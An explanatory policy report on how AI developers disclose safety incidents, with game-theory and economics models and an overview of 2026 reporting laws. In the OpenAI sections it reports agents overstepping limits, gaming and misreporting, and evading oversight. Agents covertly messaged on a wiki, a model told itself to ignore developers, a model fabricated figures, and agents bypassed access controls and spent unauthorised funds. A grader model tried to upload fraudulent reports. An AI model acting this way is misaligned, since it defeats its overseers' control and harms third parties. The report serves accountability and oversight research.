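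This explanation has some merit. Hugging Face was a victim with a security problem to fix, while the wiki was an almost abandoned website full of strange posts. The Next Web notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki doesn't clearly fit either category.

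The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse for refusing to answer a direct question. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague, Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company would not answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when it received the report.

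Stan thinks OpenAI tends to publish categories of risk and withhold the specific instances. Around the time of the wiki story, for example, it told the public that its new model, Astra, sometimes tries to evade oversight. That warning is true and does the company little harm, but readers can't learn from it that thousands of such messages are already on somebody else's website.

### Who decides what OpenAI publishes

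On 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with its first six case reports. The company said that the lack of a systematic approach had made its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, OpenAI promises a public report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish a case can take it to senior leadership.

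The criteria are loose. The framework covers unexpected or concerning behaviour during training, testing and use, and it favours openness when it is unclear how important a case is. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, its own staff decide what qualifies, and they can delay details for security or legal reasons. The slow track will generally apply to complex cases that involve third parties. Delay may be justified in these cases, for example to give a victim time to fix a weakness, and OpenAI may publish an early notice, but these are also the cases that people outside the company most need to know about.

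The first six reports covered some odd behaviour. An unreleased Astra model kept summaries of its own work, and in 27 of them it wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers' messages. Another model searched for leaked passwords, then made up earnings figures when it still couldn't find the real ones. In a third case, agents exchanged messages through an internal software store, as others had done through the wiki.

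By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. The payment happened on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until September, and a six-day deadline doesn't help much when an incident goes unnoticed for more than two months.

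The framework has worked faster on newer cases. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The case became public within ten days.

### Did exposure work?

An optimist would point to how quickly OpenAI changed. It went from silence about one incident to public reports on six within two weeks and 19 within six weeks. Several of these happened in training runs or on internal systems, where outsiders had no obvious way to find them. OpenAI could have kept quiet about those with little risk, so fear of another scandal seems to have made it more open than the threat of discovery alone would have.

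Anthropic had also begun to report its own incidents. On 30 July, before the wiki story, it disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was planning an independent review with METR, an outside evaluator. In October it revealed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. When two leading developers publish their failures, other developers' silence becomes harder to explain, which is how unraveling is supposed to start.

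Sceptics can point to what happened before 4 September. OpenAI's officials had known about the wiki for weeks, but the company said nothing until two people with no access to its systems found the site and a news agency published the story. The discovery was partly luck, because the agents had picked a public website and signed their posts. If the agents had used only internal systems, Von Arx and Byrd would have had no edits to find, and the framework might not exist.

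The sceptic can also question what the 19 cases prove, because OpenAI chose them and outsiders don't know how many others its staff flagged. Publishing 19 cases would be impressive if staff had flagged 20, but not if they had flagged 500. It would help if OpenAI regularly reported how many flagged cases it had decided not to publish, although outsiders would have to trust the count. Concern for reputation may also not be the only reason OpenAI disclosed the later cases. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, so by then OpenAI also had the government to worry about.

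The sceptic is right about the first disclosure, but the optimist has the stronger case on the later ones. Exposure seems to have led OpenAI to expect more harm from staying silent. It is hard to say how long that will last, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI can change it or apply it more narrowly once attention moves elsewhere. The framework also applies only to OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, founder of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that a more durable solution would be to expand the law so that the public hears about the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

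Publishing can also hurt a developer's reputation. Each new batch of reports brought OpenAI headlines about rogue agents, while a developer that published nothing, or had never looked through its logs, got none. Readers who judge companies by the number of incidents they report will think better of that developer than of OpenAI, even if the developer's agents behave worse.

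## Does a public warning help competitors, and would a confidential report avoid this?

A public warning about a dangerous AI system can help competitors, because they may learn from it that the developer has made progress. Software companies that hear about a new hacking model may hurry to fix their programs, but the news may also prompt a rival lab to build a similar model. A confidential report would keep the news from the rival unless it leaked, but fewer of the people who need the news would get it.

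### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company decided not to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, and the company was discussing the model with US officials.

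Anthropic had to withhold most of its evidence because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead published cryptographic hashes of the withheld documents. A hash is a short code computed from a document that lets anyone check later that the document has not changed. They promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

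Competitors learned a good deal from the announcement. It included benchmark scores, and Carlini and colleagues reported that the model wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser 181 times in a test where Anthropic's previous best model succeeded twice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

The case can't show whether any rival sped up. News of the model had already leaked on 26 March, when outsiders found a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) reported that the draft described the model as far ahead of all others in cyber capabilities. OpenAI widened defenders' access to its own cyber models on 14 April, but it had started that programme in February, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) doesn't mention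 Anthropic. Giving defenders more access is also different from speeding up research.

By June, an OpenAI model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026)). The Council on Foreign Relations had cited reports that OpenAI was about six months behind, so OpenAI caught up on this test sooner than expected. But the estimate was rough, and OpenAI may have been closer than people thought.

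Mathematics offers a clearer example of a lab reacting to news of progress. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI heard rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions. It launched its own effort the same day, and by 5 September its agents had solved one of them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) cites both the rumours and the strength of a new internal model as reasons for the effort. A lab can evidently change its plans within a day, although these rumours had nothing to do with safety.

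### A sender and a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the problem as a game between two labs, a sender and a rival. The sender has tested its system and may have verifiable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone but the rival could still catch up. If it has evidence, it can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning proves that the hazard exists and prompts defenders to act, but doesn't directly reveal whether the sender's research is advanced.

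The rival then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates, for example by bringing forward a training run. Its gain from accelerating is

v − c − h,

where v is the commercial value of moving early, c is the cost of doing so, and h is the extra accident risk that the rival takes on if the hazard is real. In Ding's numerical example, v is 10 if the sender is advanced and 0 if it isn't, while c and h are both 3. After a warning, the rival therefore gains 4 by accelerating if the sender is advanced and loses 6 if it isn't. Accelerating pays only if the chance that the sender is advanced is above 60%.

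Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. In the example, a fifth of labs hold hazard evidence, and 70% of those are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. If the rival saw a warning from a randomly chosen lab with evidence, it would accelerate. But labs choose whether to warn, and the sender's payoff from warning is

b − k − Kx.

Here b is the lab's private return from the lower risk of an accident and any outside reward. The cost of preparing the warning, k, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. K is what the lab loses if the rival accelerates, and x is the chance that it does. K is 3 for an advanced lab, which has a valuable lead to protect, and 1 for other labs, so the most advanced labs withhold most.

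Suppose b is 4. If the rival never accelerated, a third of the labs with evidence would warn, and 70% of the warnings would come from advanced labs, so the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, only 8% of advanced labs would warn, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced labs would send 44% of the warnings, so the rival wouldn't want to accelerate.

In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings. Among labs with evidence, 18% of advanced labs and 28% of other labs warn. Exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and not. If an advanced lab and another lab have the same evidence and the same preparation cost of 3, the advanced lab stays silent and the other warns.

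### Why rewarding warnings can backfire

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them, praise the labs that send them or offer legal protection. In Ding's model, these incentives do produce more warnings. Advanced labs that would otherwise have stayed silent now issue them, so a warning becomes a stronger sign of progress. The rival therefore accelerates more often, which deters some advanced labs from warning.

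The share of warnings that come from advanced labs stays at 60% until the return reaches 6.6. An official who tracked only the number of warnings and their senders would think the policy was working, even though each doubling of the return would make acceleration four times as frequent.

In the example, the defence that follows a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration by the rival raises it by 4. At a return of 4, acceleration adds an average of about 2.4 points per warning, so a warning still lowers risk by about 0.6 points on average. Because warnings are rare, overall accident risk falls by only 0.024 points from a starting level of 3.6%. At a return of 7, the rival always accelerates, and each warning raises risk by a net 1 point.

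In this model, a small reward for warning people reduces accident risk more than no reward does. The lab's own interest in avoiding an accident gives it a return of 0.75, and the risk is lowest when a reward brings the total to about 2.5. If the total exceeds 4.95, warnings do more harm than good. With no reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk. The lab would suffer in an accident too, so it would warn people and accept a faster rival only if the warning made an accident less likely.

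### Adding a confidential channel

Ding then lets the lab report confidentially to defenders. A confidential report gives only two-thirds as much protection as a public warning, perhaps because fewer defenders hear about the hazard, and it lowers the lab's return from 4 to 3.75. An advanced lab loses 3 if a public warning triggers acceleration, so it will give up the 0.25 and report confidentially if the chance of acceleration is more than about 8%.

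That 8% becomes the upper limit on how often the rival accelerates. If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced lab would use the confidential channel and only less advanced labs would warn publicly, so a public warning would give the rival no reason to accelerate.

| | Return of 4 | Return of 7 | Return of 4, confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs with evidence that report it | 18% | 33% | 31% |
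| Other labs with evidence that report it | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| Public warnings that trigger acceleration | 61% | 100% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

Adding a confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Only about a third of the advanced labs that report use the channel, and roughly four-fifths of the total reduction still comes from public warnings, which now trigger much less acceleration. Another outcome is also possible in the model, in which every lab that reports does so confidentially because the rival would read any public warning as a sign that the lab is advanced. Accident risk would then fall by 0.125 points.

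The same numbers are a reason to be cautious about compulsory publication. If the law required every lab with hazard evidence to publish it, advanced labs would send 70% of the warnings, the rival would accelerate every time, and accident risk would rise by 0.2 points. If the law required them all to report confidentially instead, the risk would fall by 0.4 points, as long as nothing leaked.

### How much depends on the assumptions

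Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe real labs, and some of the results depend on them. For example, the rival in the model hesitates partly because an accident would hurt it too. If it expected to bear only a third of the loss Ding assumes, because most of the harm would fall on strangers, it would accelerate after every warning even at a return of 4, and warnings would slightly raise accident risk. A lab's willingness to warn is also less reassuring if the warning protects its own users while a faster race endangers other people.

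The result reverses if the rival can't catch up. News that the sender is far ahead would then discourage the rival, so advanced labs would have more reason than others to warn. Anthropic's lead doesn't seem to have been that secure. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks, a large lead but one competitors could hope to close.

Ding's model has no leaks, but it can be extended to include them. Only advanced labs use the confidential channel, so a rival that learned of a leaked report would know the sender was advanced and would accelerate. If one report in ten leaked, the channel would be less attractive to advanced labs, and public warnings would trigger acceleration 18% of the time instead of 8%. The reduction in accident risk would shrink from 0.159 to about 0.127 points. If more than about half of the reports leaked, no lab would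 use the channel. Leaks are a realistic worry, since the world first heard of Mythos through one. Just Security reports that at least one group later gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors.

Real warnings also tend to reveal more than Ding's do. Anthropic could have left out the benchmark scores, but it could hardly have warned people about thousands of newly found flaws without revealing that its model was good at finding them. When a dangerous capability is also a commercial one, as in cybersecurity, warning about it is nearly the same as announcing progress. A rival would probably learn less from evidence that a model sometimes deceives its users.

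Withholding the model may have slowed some competitors even if the warning spurred them on. Trailing labs can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. A Chinese commentator quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* expected them to lose this option if the leading models were not publicly available.

### Telling different people different things

A developer can disclose a risk to some parties without making it public. The 2024 scheme from Kolt and colleagues, an early example of tiered reporting, reserves the most sensitive details for governments. It would also let a developer send some findings only to particular agencies, such as evidence of hacking ability to a cybersecurity agency. Ding cites a related 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for coordinated confidential disclosure.

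The scheme from Kolt and colleagues would send evidence of dangerous capabilities to other developers, who, according to Ding's model, might respond by accelerating. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the sender's name from some reports to protect its reputation, which might help here too. But they concede that readers could sometimes guess the sender from the tests described, and with only a few labs at the frontier, this would often be easy.

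Since then, developers have mostly improvised. In April, Anthropic let partners use Mythos Preview, including Google, a competitor, but not OpenAI, which had to rely on the public announcement. Developers can also cooperate against a common threat. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster*, citing Bloomberg, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about Chinese labs' attempts to distil their models.

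Companies can also avoid singling out the leader by issuing a joint public warning. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A rival can't tell from such a letter which signatory has made progress, but the letter is also too general for a hospital to learn which program to patch.

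The most recent case combined several of these tiers. In July, Anthropic published new attacks on two cryptographic methods, neither of which affected any system in use (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI later separately found weaknesses in cryptography that does protect the internet, and disclosed much less. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods.

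### What secrecy costs

Confidential reports put little public pressure on a developer because customers, journalists and investors don't see them. OpenAI reported its agents' activity on the German wiki to the European Commission, but it created a public reporting framework only after the press exposed the incident.

Secrecy also makes it harder to notice regulatory capture, where officials serve the companies they are meant to supervise. Kolt and colleagues want the officials who receive reports to be independent, but outsiders can hardly judge that if they don't know what the officials were told. Outsiders faced a similar difficulty in June 2026, although that case looks more like politics than capture. Export controls barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its latest models, while OpenAI released a comparable cyber model with little resistance. Axios could not establish why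 the companies were treated differently, and cited reports that personality clashes had contributed.

Two days later, the White House, which knew about the capabilities of OpenAI's next model, asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Early briefings therefore let officials act before the public is exposed to a model. But if a developer expects candour to delay its launch, it has a reason to tell officials less next time.

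A regulator could limit the secrecy by publishing the hash of each confidential report when it arrives and the report itself after a set period, much as Carlini and colleagues promised to do for software flaws. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential logs of all evaluations and compare them with the warnings labs choose to publish. Confidential filings under laws such as SB 53 might supply part of that record.

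It also matters how many defenders a confidential report leaves out. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at first, and everyone else had to wait for them to find and fix the flaws. In Ding's example with a return of 4, public warnings trigger so much acceleration that a leak-proof confidential channel alone would do better even if it gave only 15% as much protection. Without an outside reward, public warnings trigger little acceleration, and the channel would have to give about 73% as much protection to match them. Confidentiality is therefore easiest to justify when rivals are likely to react strongly to a public warning.

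Partial secrecy can also cause confusion. On 2 December, three US agencies said that the cryptographic discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries a significant threat in a separate notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Defenders could still start work without knowing the details, because they already knew the remedy was to move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses don't affect. A hospital whose software has an undisclosed flaw has no such option until somebody writes a patch.

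## Does a duty to disclose discourage companies from testing?

In theory, a duty to disclose can discourage testing, because a company has less to gain from looking for risks if it can't keep a bad result to itself. No published evidence appears to show that AI companies have tested less for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if they had.

If a duty to disclose discourages testing, that could change how compulsory reporting compares with voluntary reporting. Ding assumes that the same share of labs hold evidence of a hazard whatever the law requires. In Ding's example, if a duty to report confidentially led 60% of the labs that would have found a hazard to stop looking, the duty would lower accident risk only about as much as letting labs choose whether and how to report.

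### Paying to find out

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that each make a different product and don't know how much harm it will do to buyers. A firm can pay to find out, and the cost varies by firm. Buyers know the average harm but can't see whether a firm has tested.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that tests will publish a good result and hide a bad one. As in Dye's model, unraveling stops short of full disclosure because buyers can't tell a firm hiding a bad result from one that hasn't tested. A mandatory rule requires any firm that has tested to publish the result. Buyers then know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they assume its product does average harm.

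Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms already know. Buyers see the bad results, and they no longer undervalue untested products because they suspect the makers of hiding bad results. But it also makes testing less valuable to a firm, which can no longer hide a bad result and no longer looks suspicious if it doesn't test. Fewer firms test, so some safe products never get the evidence that would have persuaded people to buy them.

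Either rule can be better for society, depending on the numbers. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that a legislator could use to choose between them.

### An example with one test

In a simplified version of the model, several AI labs each sell a different product that costs nothing to make. Buyers' valuations of each product are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Each product is equally likely to be harmless or to do $60 of harm to each buyer, and a test reveals which. Unlike in the full model, the test costs every lab the same. All amounts are per potential buyer.

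If buyers expect harm H, only those who value the product at more than the price p plus H will buy it. The lab's profit is

p(100 − p − H) / 100,

which is highest when p = (100 − H) / 2. Total surplus is what the product is worth to the people who buy it, minus the harm and the cost of testing.

| | Buyers know harm is $0 | Buyers know harm is $60 | Nobody knows, buyers expect $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
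| Price | $50 | $20 | $35 |
| Share who buy | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Lab's profit before testing costs | $25 | $4 | $12.25 |
| Total surplus before testing costs | $37.50 | $6 | $18.375 |

Under mandatory disclosure, a lab that tests earns $25 or $4, an average of $14.50. A lab that doesn't test earns $12.25. Testing is worth only $2.25 to a lab, less than the $3 or $5 it costs, so no lab tests and total surplus is $18.375.

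Under voluntary disclosure, a lab that finds no harm says so. When the other labs all test, buyers take silence to mean $60 of harm, so a lab that skipped the test would earn only $4. Testing raises its average profit, before the cost of the test, by $10.50 to $14.50, so every lab tests whether the test costs $3 or $5. Total surplus before testing costs averages $21.75. Subtracting a $3 test leaves $18.75, slightly more than under mandatory disclosure, while subtracting a $5 test leaves $16.75, which is less than under mandatory disclosure.

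The test adds $3.375 to total surplus, so voluntary disclosure is better only if the test costs between $2.25 and $3.375. If it costs less, labs test under either rule. If it costs more, labs under voluntary disclosure may still pay for it to avoid being mistaken for dangerous ones, even though the information is worth less to society than the test costs.

The example leaves out one drawback of voluntary disclosure, which is that bad news can stay hidden. Every lab in the example tests, so people can infer a bad result from a lab's silence and nobody is misled. Polinsky and Shavell give examples in which only half of the firms can test cheaply, so a silent firm may not have tested at all. The product is worth 5 to most buyers and 7 to the rest, and it does harm of 4 or 6. When the higher harm has a 20% chance, the same firms test under both rules. Mandatory disclosure does better, 0.79 to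 0.70, because under voluntary disclosure some people buy a product that does them more harm than good. When the higher harm has a 75% chance, no firm tests if it must publish the result. Voluntary disclosure then does better, 0.163 to 0.15, because some firms test, find the lower harm and attract buyers who would otherwise have stayed away.

Much depends on how far the seller profits from good information. In an earlier version of the paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) explain that Shavell's 1994 model always favoured mandatory disclosure because its sellers captured the whole benefit of a sale, and so tested exactly as much as was best for society. If the labs in the example could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, the test would be worth $4.50 both to the lab and to society. The lab would then run a $3 test but not a $5 one, even if it had to publish the result. AI developers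 that negotiate prices with each business customer may come closer to this than those that sell everyone the same subscription.

### If the company pays for the harm

Negligence liability makes no difference in Polinsky and Shavell's model. A firm pays damages only if it took less care in making the product than the courts require, so every firm takes enough care and none pays. Buyers therefore still bear the harm, and either disclosure rule can be better. This result concerns only care in making the product. A court might also decide that failing to test was careless, which would give firms another reason to test.

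Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Buyers expect full compensation, so they don't care how harmful the product is, and publishing a result doesn't change sales. A firm still has some reason to test, because it learns from the result how much compensation it will owe and therefore what price to charge. In the example with the labs, the test is again worth $2.25, so no lab pays $3 or $5 for it under either rule.

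The rules are equivalent only because the victims are buyers and compensation leaves them no worse off. Suppose each lab could pay for only half the harm. Buyers would then bear up to $30 themselves and would want to know about it. If testing cost $3 and buyers inferred nothing from the price, every lab would test under voluntary disclosure and none would under mandatory disclosure.

Strangers need the information so they can take precautions. A hospital that never bought the AI system can't protect itself by refusing to buy, but it can fix its software if it hears about an attack in time. Damages paid years later may not make up for a patient's death, so whether the law requires disclosure matters to the hospital even if the law also promises compensation.

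Strict liability may encourage disclosure when customers can protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell note that a strictly liable firm would then want to publish even bad news, so that customers take the right precautions. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2008) compares mandatory disclosure with reliance on lawsuits and finds that the better policy depends partly on how much liability a firm actually faces.

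### Why AI developers may differ

Unlike the firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model, AI developers can make a product safer after testing it, and they have good reason to find a fault before their customers do. Both make them more willing to test under either rule.

In the model, a firm that hasn't tested its product also knows no more about it than buyers do, but in practice a developer often suspects how a test would turn out. If it expects a bad result, it has more reason to skip the test when it would have to publish the result. Polinsky and Shavell point out that buyers would then treat an untested product as worse than average, which would restore some of the pressure to test.

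A bad result can also harm an AI developer in ways other than lost sales. In the model, a free test is always worth running, even under mandatory disclosure, because the firm can at least adjust its price. The test may not be worth running if a bad result could lead a regulator to delay the launch.

Marlow, the invented developer, had to choose between a quick test of its model's hacking ability and a slow, thorough one. Suppose the slow test costs $2 million and saves Marlow $6 million on average by finding faults early. Marlow will run it if it can keep the result to itself. Now suppose the test has a one in four chance of finding something Marlow must report, and the report would delay the launch at a cost of $30 million. The duty then adds $7.5 million to the average cost of the slow test, which is more than the test saves, so Marlow would choose the quick test even if the slow one were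 free.

A duty to disclose probably discourages some tests more than others. Developers have commercial reasons to measure hacking ability, since a model that can hack can also find security flaws for paying customers, and they already advertise their scores. A test of whether a model deceives the people supervising it is much less useful for marketing, so a developer that had to publish the result might be more tempted to skip it.

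### Ordering the tests

The most direct way to keep companies testing is to require the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would do no harm if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. The drug industry shows that heavy testing can coexist with duties to report. US regulators require drug companies to run trials before selling a new drug and to report serious and unexpected side effects in writing. According to Polinsky and Shavell, drug companies spent $51.3 billion on research and development in 2005, most of it on testing products.

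Required tests are often narrow, and Polinsky and Shavell give bicycles and mattresses as examples. US rules make bicycle manufacturers test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't make them test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but not for the toxicity of the smoke.

Regulators also need to know when a test is worth its cost. In the lab example, a regulator should order the test if it costs $3 but not if it costs $5. The lab knows the cost and may exaggerate it.

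Tests for AI are even harder to specify than tests for mattresses, where regulators at least know that the hazard is fire. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating frontier systems' capabilities and tendencies as nascent, and notes that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after release. Nobody writing a test in early 2026 would have thought to check whether AI agents might use an abandoned German wiki as a message board.

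Even for a known danger, a rule needs to be specific. If it said only "test for hacking ability", Marlow could satisfy it with the quick test, in which the model refuses. A better rule would spell out the conditions of the slow test. But the methods soon go out of date, and *The Singapore Consensus* warns that techniques for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. More fundamentally, Guha and colleagues point out that a rule may demand something that no existing technique can deliver, or a quality such as fairness that experts measure in conflicting ways.

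Required tests seem worthwhile, despite these problems, for dangers that experts already understand, such as models helping with cyberattacks. Legislators can at most require developers to keep looking for dangers that nobody has thought of and to explain how they look. The European Union already requires some testing of the most capable models.

### Penalising ignorance

A regulator could instead fine labs that don't test. Suppose the labs in the example must publish their results, and the fine is $1.125 per potential buyer. Avoiding the fine and learning the result are together worth $3.375 to a lab, exactly what the test adds to total surplus. The labs therefore test if it costs $3 and pay the fine if it costs $5, which is the better outcome for society in each case. The regulator doesn't need to know what the test costs, but it does need to know what the test is worth, which is difficult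 when the danger is poorly understood.

A harsher penalty can lead to too much testing. If the law required buyers to assume that every untested product did $60 of harm, testing would be worth $10.50 to a lab, as it is under voluntary disclosure, and labs would pay $5 for a test worth $3.375. The extra testing may be acceptable when a catastrophe is possible, because the harm to strangers could make a test worth far more than buyers alone would pay, but it is harder to justify for small faults.

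Any such penalty depends on the regulator being able to tell a serious test from a token one and to find out what the company has learned. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state has at least some chance of finding this out, because it can demand documents and question people under oath. A company might respond by testing informally and writing little down, especially if its records could also help people sue it. The regulator would then have trouble proving that the company knew about the danger.

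A decision maker does not always benefit from seeing every test. Herresthal (2020), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, considers a decision maker who must approve or reject something, and an agent with lower standards who can run one test after another. The agent benefits from hiding the tests only if the decision maker is already fairly inclined to approve. In another version of the paper, Herresthal found that when the two disagree enough about acceptable errors, the decision maker does at least as well if the agent tests in private and chooses what to reveal. One possible reason is that an agent whose tests are all visible may stop as soon as the results look good enough.

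### Have AI companies tested less?

No published study seems to show that AI companies have run fewer tests or kept fewer records because they would have to report the results. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because reporting laws for frontier AI are new and companies don't announce the tests they decide not to run.

In the closest known case, some people at OpenAI reportedly resisted a wider search for incidents like the one on the German wiki, though the company partly disputes this. Even if the reports are right, the resistance may have come from fear of bad publicity or lawsuits rather than from a duty to disclose.

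Proposals for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies face a similar trade-off. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let evaluators in if little or nothing becomes public. But then outsiders can't judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix any problems the evaluators found. The effect on developers' willingness is a prediction, and nobody seems to have measured it.

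Economists are still working on the theory. Ding cites a 2026 paper by Friehe and Schulte on how mandatory and voluntary disclosure affect firms' decisions to test. Ding also points out that the effects of a new law are hard to study because a change in reported findings may partly reflect a change in which evaluations companies run. If reports of dangerous capabilities fell by half after a law took effect, the models might have become safer, or the labs might have stopped testing for them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many tests each lab ran before and after the law, and how thorough they were.

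## What do AI reporting laws require, and what have they brought to light?

AI reporting laws mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, describe each new model and confidentially report very serious incidents to officials. These laws have revealed few incidents. California's law did not cover the most prominent one of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although OpenAI did report it to the European Commission. California's law has been more useful for checking whether companies keep their promises, and a watchdog has used it to accuse OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework.

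### Who has to tell what to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally.

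A large developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and their results. It may black out trade secrets and details that would threaten security if published. It must then explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years.

The risks in question are only "catastrophic" ones, which the act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about the risk that its chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice.

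Some information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to it. These filings are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting in January 2027, so outsiders don't yet know how many incidents developers have reported.

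The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose more to officials and less to the public. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. Companies may sign a code of practice that explains how to comply.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk |
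| Given to officials in confidence | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
| Incidents covered | Death or injury in certain cases, a catastrophe, or dangerous deception of the developer | Death, serious harm to health, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
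| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither was in force when the incidents of 2026 happened. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

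Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Most of its obligations fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that developers must start making disclosures to the state in January 2027 but don't need a safety framework or an outside audit until January 2028. The audit requirement is the main difference from the other two states' laws. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped a similar requirement during negotiations that the industry strongly influenced.

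### What deployers have to report

SB 53 places no duties on a company that only uses another company's model. For example, a hospital that sees a model do something dangerous can report a critical safety incident, as any member of the public can, but it doesn't have to.

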